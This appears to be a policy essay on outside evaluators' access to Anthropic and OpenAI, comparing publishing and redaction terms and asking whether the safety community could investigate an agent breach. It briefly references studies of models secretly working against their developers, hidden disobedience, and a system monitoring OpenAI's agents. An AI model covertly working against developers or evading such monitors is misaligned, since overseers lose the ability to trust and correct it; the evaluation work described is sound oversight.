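On 15 October Anthropic gave six METR staff access much like that of its own risk assessment teams. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that the METR staff have company computers, office space and internal tools. Anthropic employees may talk to them as they would to a colleague, except about customer data, legally privileged matters and the design of Anthropic's models.

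METR is the only evaluator with this much access. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) describes two lower levels of access. Evaluators at the middle level receive less information but can publish without permission. Those at the lowest level, such as the biosecurity group SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish.

OpenAI announced agreements with four evaluators on 16 November. Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. Transluce will spend six weeks judging the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests, and Goodfire will study models' internal computations during training.

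The blogger thezvi quotes the companies' terms at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. The table compares four arrangements, including the two from the summer.

| Outside team | People and time | Subject | Right to publish | Company's power to redact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, on the breach | 3 people, 6 days on site | Seven agreed questions | Full report | Any non-public information except the scope and general terms |
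| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, on monitoring | 2 people, about 3 weeks | The system that monitors OpenAI's agents | Broad summary | Sensitive information, and the team could not reveal redactions on its own |
| METR at Anthropic | 6 people | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Own assessments, without approval | Only narrow categories set in advance, and METR may say whether it thinks a redaction was justified |
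| Apollo at OpenAI | 6 people, 4 months | Hidden disobedience by models, and whether OpenAI would detect it | Two reports | Confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |

Apollo has better terms than the summer's investigators had. It has months instead of days, and can explain how a redaction weakens its conclusions. But OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential evidence behind a finding, and "confidential" is a broader category than Anthropic's. Apollo also may not publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal.

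The other agreements are narrower. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. OpenAI concedes that METR's assessment will cover less than METR had proposed. Goodfire will publish some of what it learns, but it works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, an arrangement thezvi compares to contract work. OpenAI had reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion.

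thezvi welcomes the four agreements but argues that they break Altman's promise. The evaluators cannot read OpenAI's internal chat, and none of them will check whether the company keeps its own safety commitments. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, adds that in many cases OpenAI approves the members of the teams and chooses which employees they may interview. The criticism is fair. Anthropic lets METR study how the company behaves, while OpenAI has mostly invited evaluators to study its models and tests. The breach showed why the company's behaviour needs checking, since people at OpenAI had seen warning signs and let the tests continue.

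### Did the community pass its test?

The speed of the response is the best evidence that it did. Within four weeks of reaching an agreement, three outsiders published the most detailed account of how the agents behaved. They tested how complete their data were, listed their own mistakes, and persuaded OpenAI to share much more than it first offered. Without METR and Redwood, the public would have had to rely mainly on OpenAI and Hugging Face for an account of the breach.

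The response was also limited because OpenAI chose the investigators, the dates and when the work started, and could have refused to let anyone in. A reader of the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior* contrasted this with the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air crashes. He wanted investigators of AI incidents to have the same access and editorial independence, by law if companies would not grant it.

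The shortage of investigators may be easier to fix than their lack of authority. If each of the 80 incidents in California's lawsuit needed three people for four weeks, the investigations would take 960 person-weeks, or about 20 people working for a year. That is roughly 3% of the technical safety staff McAleese counted in 2025. Many of the incidents were probably much smaller than the breach and may need less work. The harder part would be finding 20 people with enough experience.

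Routine oversight needs many more people than occasional investigations. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks, but Krell points out that banks get whole teams of examiners, with decades of established practice. By Glass.ai's count, Anthropic has about 20 safety employees for each of the six evaluators. The six can still find serious faults, but finding none in an area they had no time to study would mean little.

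So the community showed that it had the expertise to investigate the breach, with help from the company it was investigating. It has not shown that it could investigate a company that refused to cooperate, or several large incidents at once. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators called the breach a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". If that is right, waiting for each company to develop its own rules is risky.

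METR wants independent researchers to lead or review the investigation of the worst incidents. A law could require this above a set level of severity and guarantee investigators access to staff and records. Evaluators would then have less reason to worry that they might not be invited back after a harsh report. OpenAI already supports two relevant California bills, SB 813 on a system for independent safety assessments and AB 1405 on standards for AI auditors.

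Any such law would also have to address the companies' fear that evaluators could leak their secrets to rivals. METR now has agreements with both OpenAI and Anthropic, so if it leaked one company's secrets to the other, it could lose access to both.
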